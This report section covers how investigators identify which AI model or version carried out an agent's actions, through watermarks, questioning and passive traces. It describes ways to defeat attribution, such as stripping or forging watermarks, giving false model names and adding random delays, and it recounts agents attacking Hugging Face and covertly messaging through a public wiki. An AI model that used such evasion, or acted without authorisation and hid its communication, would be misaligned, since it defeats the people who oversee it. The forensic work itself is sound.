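In unmarked text of T tokens, about γT tokens fall into the favoured part by chance. If the detector counts g of them, the number of standard deviations above chance is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 favoured tokens by chance. If it contains 80, z = 30/6.12 ≈ 4.9. Under the normal approximation, the probability p that unmarked text would score this high is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. A tool call of 20 tokens with 8 favoured ones has the same share of favoured tokens, but its z is only 3/1.94 ≈ 1.5. About one in ten unmarked texts of this length would score at least as high, so the result is weak evidence of a watermark.

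### From a mark to a version

The test shows only whether a text carries the mark of one key. A developer could make versions identifiable by giving each its own key. In the online shop example, developer A would use one key for `small-1` and another for `small-2`, and the investigator would test the worker's text with both.

Each additional key tested adds another chance of a false match. An investigator who tests many keys and reports the best match should multiply p by the number of keys. With 1,000 keys, 5 × 10⁻⁷ becomes about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is still strong evidence. The normal distribution understates p a little here, and an exact calculation gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for one key and 2 × 10⁻³ for 1,000. The 20-token call becomes useless as evidence, because about a hundred of the 1,000 keys would match it equally well by chance. If the developer's change notes limit the candidates to two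 versions, the investigator has to correct for only two keys.

The developer could also use a single key and embed the version number as a message. Ten bits can number 1,024 versions. In a simple design, the software assigns some of the tokens to each bit, and the bit's value determines which part of the vocabulary the software favours for those tokens. In a text of 200 tokens, each of the ten bits would get only 20 tokens, as few as the tool call has. Longer texts and error-correcting codes make the message more reliable.

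With either method, the mark identifies the key, not the weights, because the software adds it after the model has calculated its scores. If A moved its alias to `small-2` but forgot to change the key, the new version's outputs would carry the old version's mark. When a fallback model takes over partway through a response, the provider also has to change keys at exactly that point.

Google uses a different technique, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and holds a knockout tournament among them. Random-looking numbers derived from the key decide each match, and the winner goes into the text. The detector checks whether the tokens have unusually high numbers under that key. An and colleagues report that Google evaluated the system on nearly 20 million responses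 from its Gemini models. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites Gemini as an example of SynthID-Text's use in production and lists the technique as one that doesn't carry a multi-bit message. Detecting the watermark would therefore indicate a system that uses Google's key, but it could identify the version only if Google gave each version a separate key.

### Why agents are hard to mark

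A token watermark works only where the model can choose between words, and agents often have little choice. Once the shop's worker has decided to delete the table `customers`, the command and the table name are fixed. A small change to the token scores does not change them, and a large one could break the command. Much of a program's code is similarly constrained, although comments and variable names leave some freedom.

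Even where there is a choice, the watermark mostly affects how the agent words a decision and has little influence on the decision itself, as An and colleagues point out. Investigators often can't see that wording. An and colleagues cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, of which 82.8% showed only the agent's final actions and hid its reasoning and intermediate text. Huang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a user who bookmarks and tags a post, which the software may reduce to two actions, "bookmarking" and "tagging". Other actions, such as clicking a button, may leave no text written by the model.

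Even if text survives, another model may have rewritten it. When the shop's planner summarises a worker's report, the summary carries the planner's watermark and may have lost the worker's.

In the Hugging Face attack, the commands in Hugging Face's log would have been hard to watermark, but the agents' long transcripts would have been easier. If OpenAI had used different watermark keys for HPIM and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could have used the watermarks to check the model names on the transcripts. METR would still have had to trust OpenAI about which key belonged to which model.

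### Recovering each agent's part from the final text

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, use watermarks to find out which agent wrote which part of a joint text. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, gives each agent its own key and slightly shifts the scores of its tokens in a pattern derived from the key. An auditor then needs only the final text and a register of the agents' keys and tokenizers (the software that divides text into tokens):

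1. The auditor's software moves a window of 64 tokens along the text and calculates how well the tokens in it match each agent's pattern.
2. At each position, it compares the best match with the second best. A lasting change in the size of this lead suggests that another agent has taken over, so the software places a boundary there.
3. It assigns each segment to the agent whose pattern fits best.

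The researchers tested teams of four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each arrangement. The method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, using only the text, assigned at most 32% correctly. Most of the advantage came from giving each agent its own key, since the better of two ordinary token watermarks, also used with separate keys, came within seven percentage points of the new method in every test.

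With four active agents, increasing the register from 4 to 12 keys lowered accuracy only slightly, from 86.3% to 86.0%. A register of all the versions in use could be much larger than 12 keys.

All the agents in these tests ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the experiment identified agents and not model versions. A developer could instead give each version its own key. This would help most with neighbouring versions that behave too similarly to tell apart without a watermark.

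Knowing which agent wrote each part also only partly helped identify the agent that had made a mistake. In one test on transcripts of failed tasks, a model correctly named the responsible agent in 54% of cases. This fell to 4% when the researchers removed the agents' names, and rose to 24% when they recovered the names from the watermarks.

Ordinary changes to the text weakened the signal gradually. Translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by 2.4%, doing the same with Chinese lowered it by 5.3%, and replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. In these tests, the auditor already knew where each segment began, and nobody was trying to remove the marks. The method also relies on everyone who runs an agent to apply the watermark honestly, which is unlikely in an attack.

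### Marking the choice of action

Some researchers put the watermark into the agent's choice of action, so that it doesn't depend on the wording. In AgentMark, the agent first lists its possible next steps with a probability for each. Suppose the shop's archiver would move a file with probability 0.5, compress it with 0.3 and delete it with 0.2. AgentMark converts the list into groups:

| Group | Probability of the group |
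|---|---|
| Move | 0.2 |
| Move or compress | 0.2 |
| Move, compress or delete | 0.6 |

A random number derived from the key and the context selects the group. The next bits of the hidden message then help select one of the group's actions, each of which is equally likely. The probability of moving the file remains 0.2 + 0.2/2 + 0.6/3 = 0.5, and the other two actions also keep their original probabilities. The first group carries no information because it has only one action. The second carries one bit, and the third about 1.6.

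Because the probabilities stay the same, the watermark should have little effect on the agent's performance. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 89.3% with the watermark and 89.5% without it. A simpler watermark that favoured certain actions reduced the rate to 78.8%.

However, the watermark carries little information. On ToolBench, a test of tool use, AgentMark carried 0.49 bits per step, or about five bits per task. Eight surplus bits kept the rate of false matches below 1%. A ten-bit version number would therefore need 18 bits, or about four tasks, and an investigator may have only one task to examine.

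To decode the watermark, the investigator also needs the list of probabilities for each step and a record of what the agent saw. When Huang and colleagues reworded what the agent saw, only 16.8% of the marked steps still gave the same bits. Anyone with records good enough for decoding would probably also have a log of which model served each call.

An and colleagues' method, SeqWM, needs less information: the sequence of actions and the options available at each step. It works like a token watermark but uses the previous three actions in place of the preceding text, so a missing entry affects only nearby steps. To decide whether a score is unusually high, the detector also calculates the score for 1,000 random keys and counts how many do at least as well as the real one. This avoids the formula for z above, which assumes independent choices, whereas an agent's successive actions usually depend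 on one another.

An and colleagues detected SeqWM's watermark with all three models and all three benchmarks they tried, with z-scores between 2.5 and 11.4. But they used long records. The paper's formula for the expected score implies that the ToolBench result drew on at least 386 actions, although a single task took no more than six. Also, with 1,000 random keys, the p-value can't be lower than 1/1,001. That would be too high for a search through 1,000 versions, so the detector would need many more random keys.

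Renaming the tools in a record can hide SeqWM's mark, because it depends on their exact names. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, instead group tools with similar meanings and mark the choice of group. They tested both approaches on ToolBench with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, 20 runs at a time, and allowed 1% false alarms:

| Condition | Exact names | Groups of similar tools |
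|---|---|---|
| Unchanged record | 100% detected | 71–84% |
| Tools renamed and redescribed | 5–17% | 49–66% |
| 30% of steps deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% |

The watermark also changed the agents' choice of action in 17% to 28% of cases. An operator whose agent administers servers may not accept that many changes.

### Removal, forgery and open weights

Paraphrasing and translation can weaken a text watermark, so a missing mark is poor evidence that a version wasn't involved. A forged mark can do more damage, because it may lead investigators to accuse the wrong developer. Ji and colleagues cite work by Jovanović and colleagues showing that someone who queries a watermarked model can learn enough about its watermarking rule to imitate the mark. According to An and colleagues, a model trained on another model's watermarked output can also inherit the mark. Text that matches the key for `small-2`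 might therefore come from a different company's model trained on `small-2`'s answers.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether action watermarks could be forged. If the groups of tools were public, a forger who had observed some marked runs could produce new ones that passed the detector every time. Making the grouping depend on a secret key reduced the pass rate to 21%, and a stronger setting reduced it to 1.2%, close to the rate of false alarms. But a forger could still reuse steps from genuine runs, and new sequences assembled from observed transitions between actions passed 76% to 98% of the time.

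In all these schemes, anyone who can detect the mark can also forge it, because the same key does both. A developer therefore has good reason not to give the key to outside investigators, who would then have to submit the text to the developer's detector and trust the result.

Anyone running an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to train the signal into the weights instead. Such a signal would have to survive any further training, and even then it could identify the original model but not necessarily the version in use. For example, if Moonshot had marked Kimi K2.5 this way, text from Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on that model, might have matched Kimi K2.5.

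### What the marking rules require

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, violations can carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

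Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the Code requires a watermark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens but makes logging optional. The watermark doesn't have to identify the version. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, quotes the corresponding rule for metadata, the information attached to a file. Signatories must record "whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated", and the Code only encourages them to add more about its origin. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a provider that wanted to include the version would need separate keys or a multi-bit watermark. If the watermark contained the version, the provider's detector would have to report it.

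The Code may still make it easier to identify the developer. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that an investigator doesn't have to try each provider's detector in turn. Regulators, law enforcement and independent researchers get free access with no limit on volume. But the law firm PLMJ notes that the Code treats watermarks in free-form text as less reliable than other marks and restricts their detection to specialists.

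Much of what an agent produces is exempt from the marking duty. According to the law firm William Fry, the duty covers agents but not source code, which the European Commission regards as a technical output. Reed Smith, another law firm, says the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) also exempt short outputs and communication between machines. The shop's delete command is both short and sent to a machine. The Guidelines require agents to disclose that they are AI when they are likely to deal directly with people, but that disclosure doesn't identify the model.

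California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025 to take effect on 2 August 2026, requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text. Where feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the AI system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The version number refers to the system as a whole, so it may stay the same when the provider changes the model inside it.

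Neither law would have identified the models that attacked Hugging Face. The attack happened three weeks before the marking requirements took effect, and the unreleased HPIM would probably have been outside their scope anyway.

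## Can a running system be identified by questioning it?

If the suspect system is still running, an investigator can question it and compare its answers with those of known models. Researchers call this active fingerprinting. Unlike watermarking, it requires no advance work by the developer. The investigator doesn't need the logs and usually doesn't need the weights.

### Asking the model its name

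Asking a model which model it is is an unreliable way to identify it. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 models this question ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 replies gave the exact name. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" all ten times.

A model can't look up its own version. Its answer comes from its training data, which contains a lot of text about other models, or from the system prompt, where an operator can write any name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) calls a model's mistake about its own identity "self-identification confusion". In *STEMMA* (2026), researchers tried to make models misidentify themselves, and most of the models that named another developer chose a famous one such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A claim to be a GPT or Claude model therefore deserves less weight than a claim to be a lesser-known model.

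Models identify their family more reliably than their exact name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models never gave their exact name but gave the right family in 314 of 320 trials. But all four came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the common guess was also correct for them. Showing a suspected model a harmful message and asking who wrote it is no more reliable. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to identify which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

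### Comparing answers

Trivial questions work much better, if the investigator has put the same questions to known models:

1. The investigator chooses questions, called probes, that have many acceptable answers.
2. They put each probe to every known model many times and count the answers. The counts form that model's reference profile.
3. They put the same probes to the suspect system.
4. They calculate how likely each known model would have been to give the suspect's answers.
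5. They name the most likely model, or none if even the best match is poor.

Yan and colleagues asked four models 20 times each to choose one of six African animals. None ever chose the buffalo or the rhino.

| Model | Zebra | Giraffe | Lion | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

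Suppose the suspect answers "lion". Yan and colleagues add one to every count, so that an answer they have never seen from a model doesn't rule that model out. The estimated probability of "lion" is then 21/26 for Kimi K2.6, 4/26 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 1/26 for each of the others. This one answer makes Kimi about five times as likely as Gemini, and each further probe multiplies the odds again. How well a probe separates the models depends heavily on its wording. When the question was which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion every time.

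Ten such probes identified the correct model out of 25 in 99.0% of cases. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 94 models with requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a smell". Forty answers identified the exact model in 92.5% of cases, compared with 1.1% for guessing. Unusual answers provide most of the information, because a model that answers "petrichor" when most others answer "lavender" tends to repeat that answer.

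Asking more questions helps to distinguish neighbouring versions. Yan and colleagues mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6.0% of trials with ten probes and in 0.2% with 21. When Parikh used all 96 of his questions, the few remaining errors were all between models in the same family.

LLMmap, an earlier method that Pasquini and colleagues presented in 2024, used a trained classifier to recognise 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy from eight specially designed queries. With the newer methods, an investigator can add a model to the candidates by collecting its answers once, which matters when developers release new versions every few weeks.

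### Exact version, family or ancestor

Choosing among 94 candidates works only if the true model is one of them. Parikh's method assigns a model it has never seen to its nearest relative. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) provides an estimate of how close that relative is likely to be. Bruckner asked 165 models for such things as a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max, for example, answered 42 every time. Bruckner then checked whether the model most similar to each one belonged to the same family. It did in 59.5% of cases, against 18.4% by chance. This figure is a more realistic guide for an unknown model than Parikh's result. Parikh's method identified the right family from forty answers 96% of the time, but the true model was always among the candidates.

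Often the investigator has a claimed identity and only needs to check it. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024, collects texts from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the claimed model, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, apply the same idea to agents, which may return no text at all. They offer the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs with different names, ask it to schedule a meeting and record its choice. They repeat this 50 times in each of 20 situations and calculate

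T = Σ (p − q)²

where p is how often the trusted copy chose a given tool, q is how often the suspect chose it, and the sum covers all the tools. To find out how large T gets by chance, they pool the answers for each situation and divide them at random 1,000 times. If the real T is larger than 95% of these random values, they reject the claimed identity. The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models, and it never rejected a model that they had compared with itself.

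A third possibility is that the suspect is a descendant of a known model, as Cursor's Composer 2 is of Kimi K2.5. *STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026; not the identity study of the same name) borrows an idea from the study of manuscripts, where shared variants suggest a common source. It finds exam questions on which the original model reliably gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives, then counts how often the suspect gives the same wrong answers. In one example with 40 questions, a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with it on 39, and an independently trained Qwen model agreed with it on 10.

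Across 770 pairs of models, this test identified 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly linking 1% of the unrelated ones. LLMmap, designed for a different task, identified only about 10% of the related pairs at the same false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues advise against using their test as the sole basis for attribution. An investigator who compares a suspect model with a hundred unrelated models should expect about one false match.

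The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base model for it. Bruckner found that its answers were as close to those of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. Parikh used different questions and found that, among the models he tested, each model's answers were closest to the other's. He points out that this similarity doesn't prove that one model derives from the other. A model's answers can also fail to reveal its known base. NVIDIA documents that one of its Nemotron models derives from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found its answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

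A test of whether one model was derived from another must be unaffected by the kinds of changes that distinguish versions. Xu and colleagues, who are concerned with copyright, want a fingerprint to survive further training, pruning (removing some weights) and merging with other models. A fingerprint that survives all this is unlikely to distinguish `small-1` from `small-2` in the online shop example.

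The same problem affects methods that look inside the model. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) record a model's activations while it processes harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is called the refusal vector, and it is similar in models with a common base. The method identified the right family for all 76 derived models they tested. Compressed copies were almost indistinguishable from their originals, while pruning and distillation (training a new model on another's outputs) weakened the signal. The method requires access to the weights, which the developer, a company hosting an open-weight model, or police who have seized a server might have. If they also have a logged output and the candidate versions' weights, recomputing the output is a better way to identify the version.

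### Questioning an agent from outside

Someone harmed by an agent usually can't send questions directly to its model, but may be able to question the agent if it comes back. Yan and colleagues designed questions for websites to present to visiting agents. The questions appear like a CAPTCHA, a puzzle used to keep out automated programs, and the agent answers them to continue its task. The researchers tested seven models in each of four agents, including OpenClaw, and no agent refused. Ten answers identified the model in 94.1% of trials, and 30 answers did so in 99.7%. Yan and colleagues present this as a security risk, because a malicious site could choose the attack that works best on the visitor's model. A site under attack could use the same questions to identify the attacking agent's model.

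The way an agent handles errors can also reveal its model. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) ask the agent to copy an awkward string exactly into a tool's input. Models divide text into tokens differently, so some of them garble the string and the tool returns an error. After the error, Llama-3-8B often cut the string short and failed again, whereas Llama-3-70B more often rewrote it in a valid format. From the first result alone, the researchers could not tell these two models apart. With the sequence of repair attempts, they reached 93% accuracy on this pair and 96.0% over all six models, even though system prompts told the models substituted for GPT-4o to claim to be GPT-4o. The six models are now old, and the method has not yet been shown to work on versions for which the probes were not optimised.

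An investigator may not want the operator to notice the questions. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) therefore had a "detective" agent hold ordinary conversations on topics such as customer service. A classifier using word choice and style picked the correct model out of six 98% of the time and distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from GPT-OSS-120B, two sizes of one open-weight model, with 95% accuracy.

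White and colleagues also tried to identify the system prompt, which is part of the configuration. Their classifier chose the right prompt from two candidates with an average accuracy of 91.4%. Accuracy fell below 80% when one prompt was a paraphrase of the other, and choosing among many prompts was much harder still.

Their other method needs no list of candidates. It estimates whether the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt, took part in two conversations. On system prompts it had not seen before, its AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. The method could link two incidents or show that a provider had quietly changed the model or system prompt, but it would not identify the model.

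### How the surrounding software changes the answers

All these methods question a whole system, and the software around the model can alter the answers. Parikh found that adding the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and adding a made-up persona lowered it by 9 to 16. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted. With this notice, Claude Sonnet 5 was identified from ten answers in only 67.1% of trials, but using 30 answers restored the rate to 96.5%.

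Checks of a claimed identity can fail more seriously, because added text may make an honest provider look dishonest. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five models fixed and tried three system prompts with each. Model equality testing wrongly rejected the model in 10 of the 15 cases, a second text-based test did so in 8, and the test of tool choices did so in one. A system prompt of a single space caused model equality testing to wrongly reject three of the five models. Such additions are common. In a scan of 75 services on OpenRouter, 44% counted more or fewer input tokens than the model's official format would produce, and in some cases this difference revealed a hidden system prompt.

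A scaffold can remove a signal entirely. Zhao and colleagues assume that the scaffold shows the model its errors and lets it try again. If the scaffold corrects the format of tool calls or stops after one failure, there may be no repairs to observe. Having a second model rewrite every reply lowered the AUC of White and colleagues' comparison by only 0.10, and ten pairs of conversations were enough to bring it back to 0.94.

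Mixing models is harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer some of the requests for GPT-4o, their test failed to detect the substitution once GPT-4o answered half of them. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, the test failed once the full model answered 40%. An agent that divides its work among several models poses a similar problem. If an investigator questioned the shop's maintenance system, the planner would probably answer, and the investigator would learn nothing about the worker that sent the delete command.

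### Audits of model providers

Audits have used these methods to check whether companies serve the models they sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known commercial models. Of 24 endpoints (models offered at particular addresses), 11 failed the identity check and three more differed substantially from the official model. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 behaved like GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. According to Wang and colleagues, the 24 endpoints belonged to only three resellers, so the failure rate may not hold for the whole market. An ordinary benchmark might have missed some of the substitutions. Qwen2.5-7B, which one reseller appeared to be serving as GPT-4o mini, scored 42.9% on a test of science questions, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%.

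Parikh found far fewer mismatches on OpenRouter. He sent each of his 96 questions four times to each of 104 endpoints for 14 open-weight models, and the audit cost $7.20. Of the 96 endpoints he could score, 92 matched their advertised model.

| Claimed model | Closest match | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | A different model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Probably Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off |
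| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 in two of three runs | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B or Grok 4.5, depending on the run | Unresolved |

The case of Llama 4 Maverick is convincing because separate kinds of evidence agree. The real Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. The endpoint gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. It charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages, the same counts as Gemma 4, while other providers of Maverick charged for 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but didn't address the token counts. By 20 October 2026, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

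The other three cases show how much harder it is to distinguish versions and settings. With reasoning turned off, other providers' Kimi K2.5 also gave answers that pointed to Kimi K2, so such answers could have come from either an older version or a changed setting. The suspicious Mistral endpoint was Mistral's own. Parikh could not determine whether Mistral was serving a newer release under the old name or the right release with a short hidden prompt.

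The mid-2024 audit of Llama providers used model equality testing, which hidden prompts can affect, so some of the 11 endpoints that failed may have served the right weights with a hidden prompt added. Even the newer test of tool choices can react to hidden prompts, and Wang and colleagues don't treat a rejection as proof of substitution.

### Questioning a system after an incident

An audit tests which model a provider is serving now, but someone investigating an incident needs to know which model it was serving at the time. If developer A had replaced `small-2` before the shop's contractor started asking questions, the answers would come from a model that had nothing to do with the deletion. The contractor would also need to find out which system prompt and settings were used that night and use the same ones.

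Comparing current answers with earlier ones would help. Parikh questioned 14 models again after a few weeks to three months, and their favourite answers were the same on 89% of the questions. Much larger differences would suggest that the model or its configuration had changed. For a few cents, the contractor could put forty questions to `small-latest` every day and save the answers. If they changed from one day to the next, the contractor would know roughly when the alias had moved, even without an announcement from the provider. The daily answers would not settle which version was running at 23:41 if the change happened that evening.

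An unreleased model is a greater problem because no outsider has a reference profile for it. Yan and colleagues tested this by hiding some of their 25 models from the list of candidates. With 20 known and five hidden models, their method recognised 89.9% of the hidden ones as unknown, at a setting that also wrongly labelled about 5% of the known ones as unknown. It mistook the rest of the hidden models for known ones. With only five known models, it recognised 97.9% of the hidden ones, so a longer list makes this mistake more likely.

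Hugging Face could in principle have put such questions to the agents while they were in its systems. It had no reference profile for HPIM, but the nearest match might still have suggested the model's family. In Bruckner's study, 90% of the GPT models were closest to another GPT model, although three in ten of the models the method assigned to the GPT family belonged to other families. A match to a GPT model might have given Hugging Face a reason to contact OpenAI before 17 July, but Hugging Face would still have needed OpenAI to name the model.

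## Can outsiders identify a model from the traces it leaves?

Once a run has ended, nobody can question the agent, so an outsider has only its posts, clicks, requests or commands to work with. Researchers call identifying the model from these traces passive fingerprinting, because the investigator doesn't control the model's input. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) also calls it "blind" if the investigator sees only the effects of the agent's tool calls and not the model's own text. By these definitions, Hugging Face's investigation of its event log was passive and blind.

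### Clicks and pauses

The owner of a web page can record what every visitor does on it. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested how much this reveals about an agent's model. They had 14 models carry out the same 1,050 tasks, looking up facts on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon. All the models used the same scaffold, and a small program in each page recorded clicks, scrolls and keystrokes and when each one happened. The researchers trained a classifier on half of the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

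The paper reports F1 scores, which are high only if the classifier finds most of a model's runs and is usually right when it picks that model. The average was about 75%, against roughly 7% for guessing. The headline figure of 96% applies to one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the four sets of tasks. The worst result was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on a set of shopping tasks. Scores were much lower for short visits. The average was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

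The classifier relied mainly on tempo, such as how long an agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. An operator can disguise an agent's tempo by adding random delays, and in tests these delays sharply reduced the classifier's scores. When the researchers retrained the classifier on delayed runs, it recovered most of its accuracy by using other patterns, such as where on the page the agent clicked. Tempo also depends on the servers that run the model. Changing the serving software for three open-weight models made little difference, but the researchers didn't vary the type of GPU or the location of the servers.

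Changing the scaffold reduced accuracy far more. When the researchers trained the classifier on one scaffold and tested it on another, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. An investigator therefore needs sample runs of every candidate model in the unknown agent's scaffold, or at least in a mix of scaffolds that includes it. To use this method, Hugging Face would have needed recordings of many models in its intruder's scaffold.

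The scaffold can be easier to recognise than the model. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded six web agents on a site they controlled. They combined request timing, request headers, details of how each agent's software set up its encrypted connection, and mouse and keyboard behaviour. A simple classifier using four features distinguished all six agents from one another, from human visitors and from conventional web crawlers without an error. Three of the agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences between them came from the software around it. A site operator who recognises Browser Use this way still doesn't know which model it is running.

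Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested the open-set problem by leaving one model at a time out of the training data and checking whether the classifier detected its runs as unfamiliar. For most models the AUC was above 0.60, only modestly better than guessing, and the best result was 0.84 for GPT-5.4. High accuracy on known models does not guarantee that a method will detect an unknown one. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, but it was among the hardest to detect as unfamiliar when it was left out. On three of the four sets of tasks its AUC was below 0.5, meaning the classifier tended to rate its runs as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on.

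### Commands and written text

Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier method, Trace, that identified an agent's model family from the commands the agent ran on a honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract intruders. It was right in 98% of sessions. The test covered a single hacking scenario and seven models, each from a different family, so it doesn't show whether commands can distinguish two versions of one model, or whether the method works when the agent has a different task.

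Pasquini and colleagues tried to obtain more revealing traces by designing the decoy around the problem. One decoy service offers what look like valuable keys but requires the agent to identify its model and to write short texts before it can have them. Two models asked for the same kind of text differ in wording, organisation and choice of detail. The investigator then proceeds in two steps:

1. If the agent has given a well-formed name of a real model, the software accepts it, unless the name is on a list of names to ignore.
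2. Otherwise, the software compares the agent's text with samples from known models and picks the closest.

This procedure identified the correct model out of 15 with 90% to 92% accuracy on two decoys. The researchers tested the text comparison on scaffolds or types of task not used for training, so this result should carry over to new attacks better than one from a single scaffold. They could also identify the scaffold from its side effects. For example, some scaffolds hide passwords from the model, so the agent later tries to log in with the masked version. Such clues identified the correct scaffold out of four in 92% of runs.

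The first step depends on the model giving its name honestly. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names no longer helped to identify the models, but the texts still did. A defender who applies the two steps in order would accept the false name and never compare the texts. It would be safer to always compare the texts and treat a mismatch with the declared name as a warning. The decoy must also be in place before the intruder arrives, so the method can't help with an attack on ordinary servers that has already happened.

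Coding agents also have distinctive working habits. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified 24 models with 91% to 99% accuracy from how they checked their edits, recovered from failures and dealt with tests that contradicted the instructions. But the researchers chose tasks that would bring out these habits and recorded every step, advantages that someone who finds only the finished code doesn't have. The researchers also fitted separate reference profiles for each of three scaffolds. When they included unprofiled models from the same families, balanced accuracy was about 80%, which is the average of the share of known models accepted as known and the share of unknown models rejected.

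### How much a match proves

All these accuracies come from experiments in which each model made a similar number of runs. In an incident, one model may have made nearly all of them, and this changes what a match is worth. If p is the share of the candidate runs that the suspected version made, s the share of its runs that the test recognises, and f the share of other runs that the test wrongly flags, the probability that a flagged run really came from the suspected version is

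P = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose the test recognises 98% of the suspected version's runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the suspected version made half of the runs, 98% of the matches are correct. If it made only 5% of them, the share of correct matches falls to 0.049/(0.049 + 0.019) ≈ 72%. More than a quarter of the matches are then false, because the other models made 19 times as many runs as the suspected version.

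In the Hugging Face attack, about 35 of the roughly 700 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest on HPIM. An outsider who had recordings of all these agents and tested each one for Sol could have measured the test's false-positive rate only on models available to them, which did not include HPIM. Because HPIM is also an OpenAI model, it may have resembled Sol much more closely than other companies' models did.

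| HPIM runs mistaken for Sol | Sol runs flagged | HPIM runs flagged | Flagged runs that are really Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 13 | 72% |
| 20% | 34 | 133 | 20% |
| 50% | 34 | 333 | 9% |

The outsider would have seen only the total number of flagged runs. In the last row, Sol made a twentieth of the attack, but 367 of the 700 runs match it, so the outsider would naturally conclude that it made about half.

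Testing more runs doesn't necessarily solve this. If two runs are known to come from the same model and the test's errors are independent, each match multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.02 = 49. Starting from odds of 1 to 19, one match gives a probability of 72% and two give more than 99%. But if HPIM shares one of Sol's habits, it probably has that habit in every run, so the errors are no longer independent and a hundred matches can all result from the same mistake.

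The outsider also has to estimate p. Public usage figures might provide a rough value for commercial models, but they don't cover unreleased ones. An outsider who can't rule out an unreleased model can still report that the traces resemble Sol more than any other model tested, which remains true even if HPIM turns out to be the source.

### The German wiki

The most prominent attribution by outsiders in 2026 didn't use a classifier. In late August, researchers including Cormac Slade Byrd and Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. Reuters reported that they found it on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. Agents had used the site as a message board, much as other agents used Artifactory before the attack on Hugging Face.

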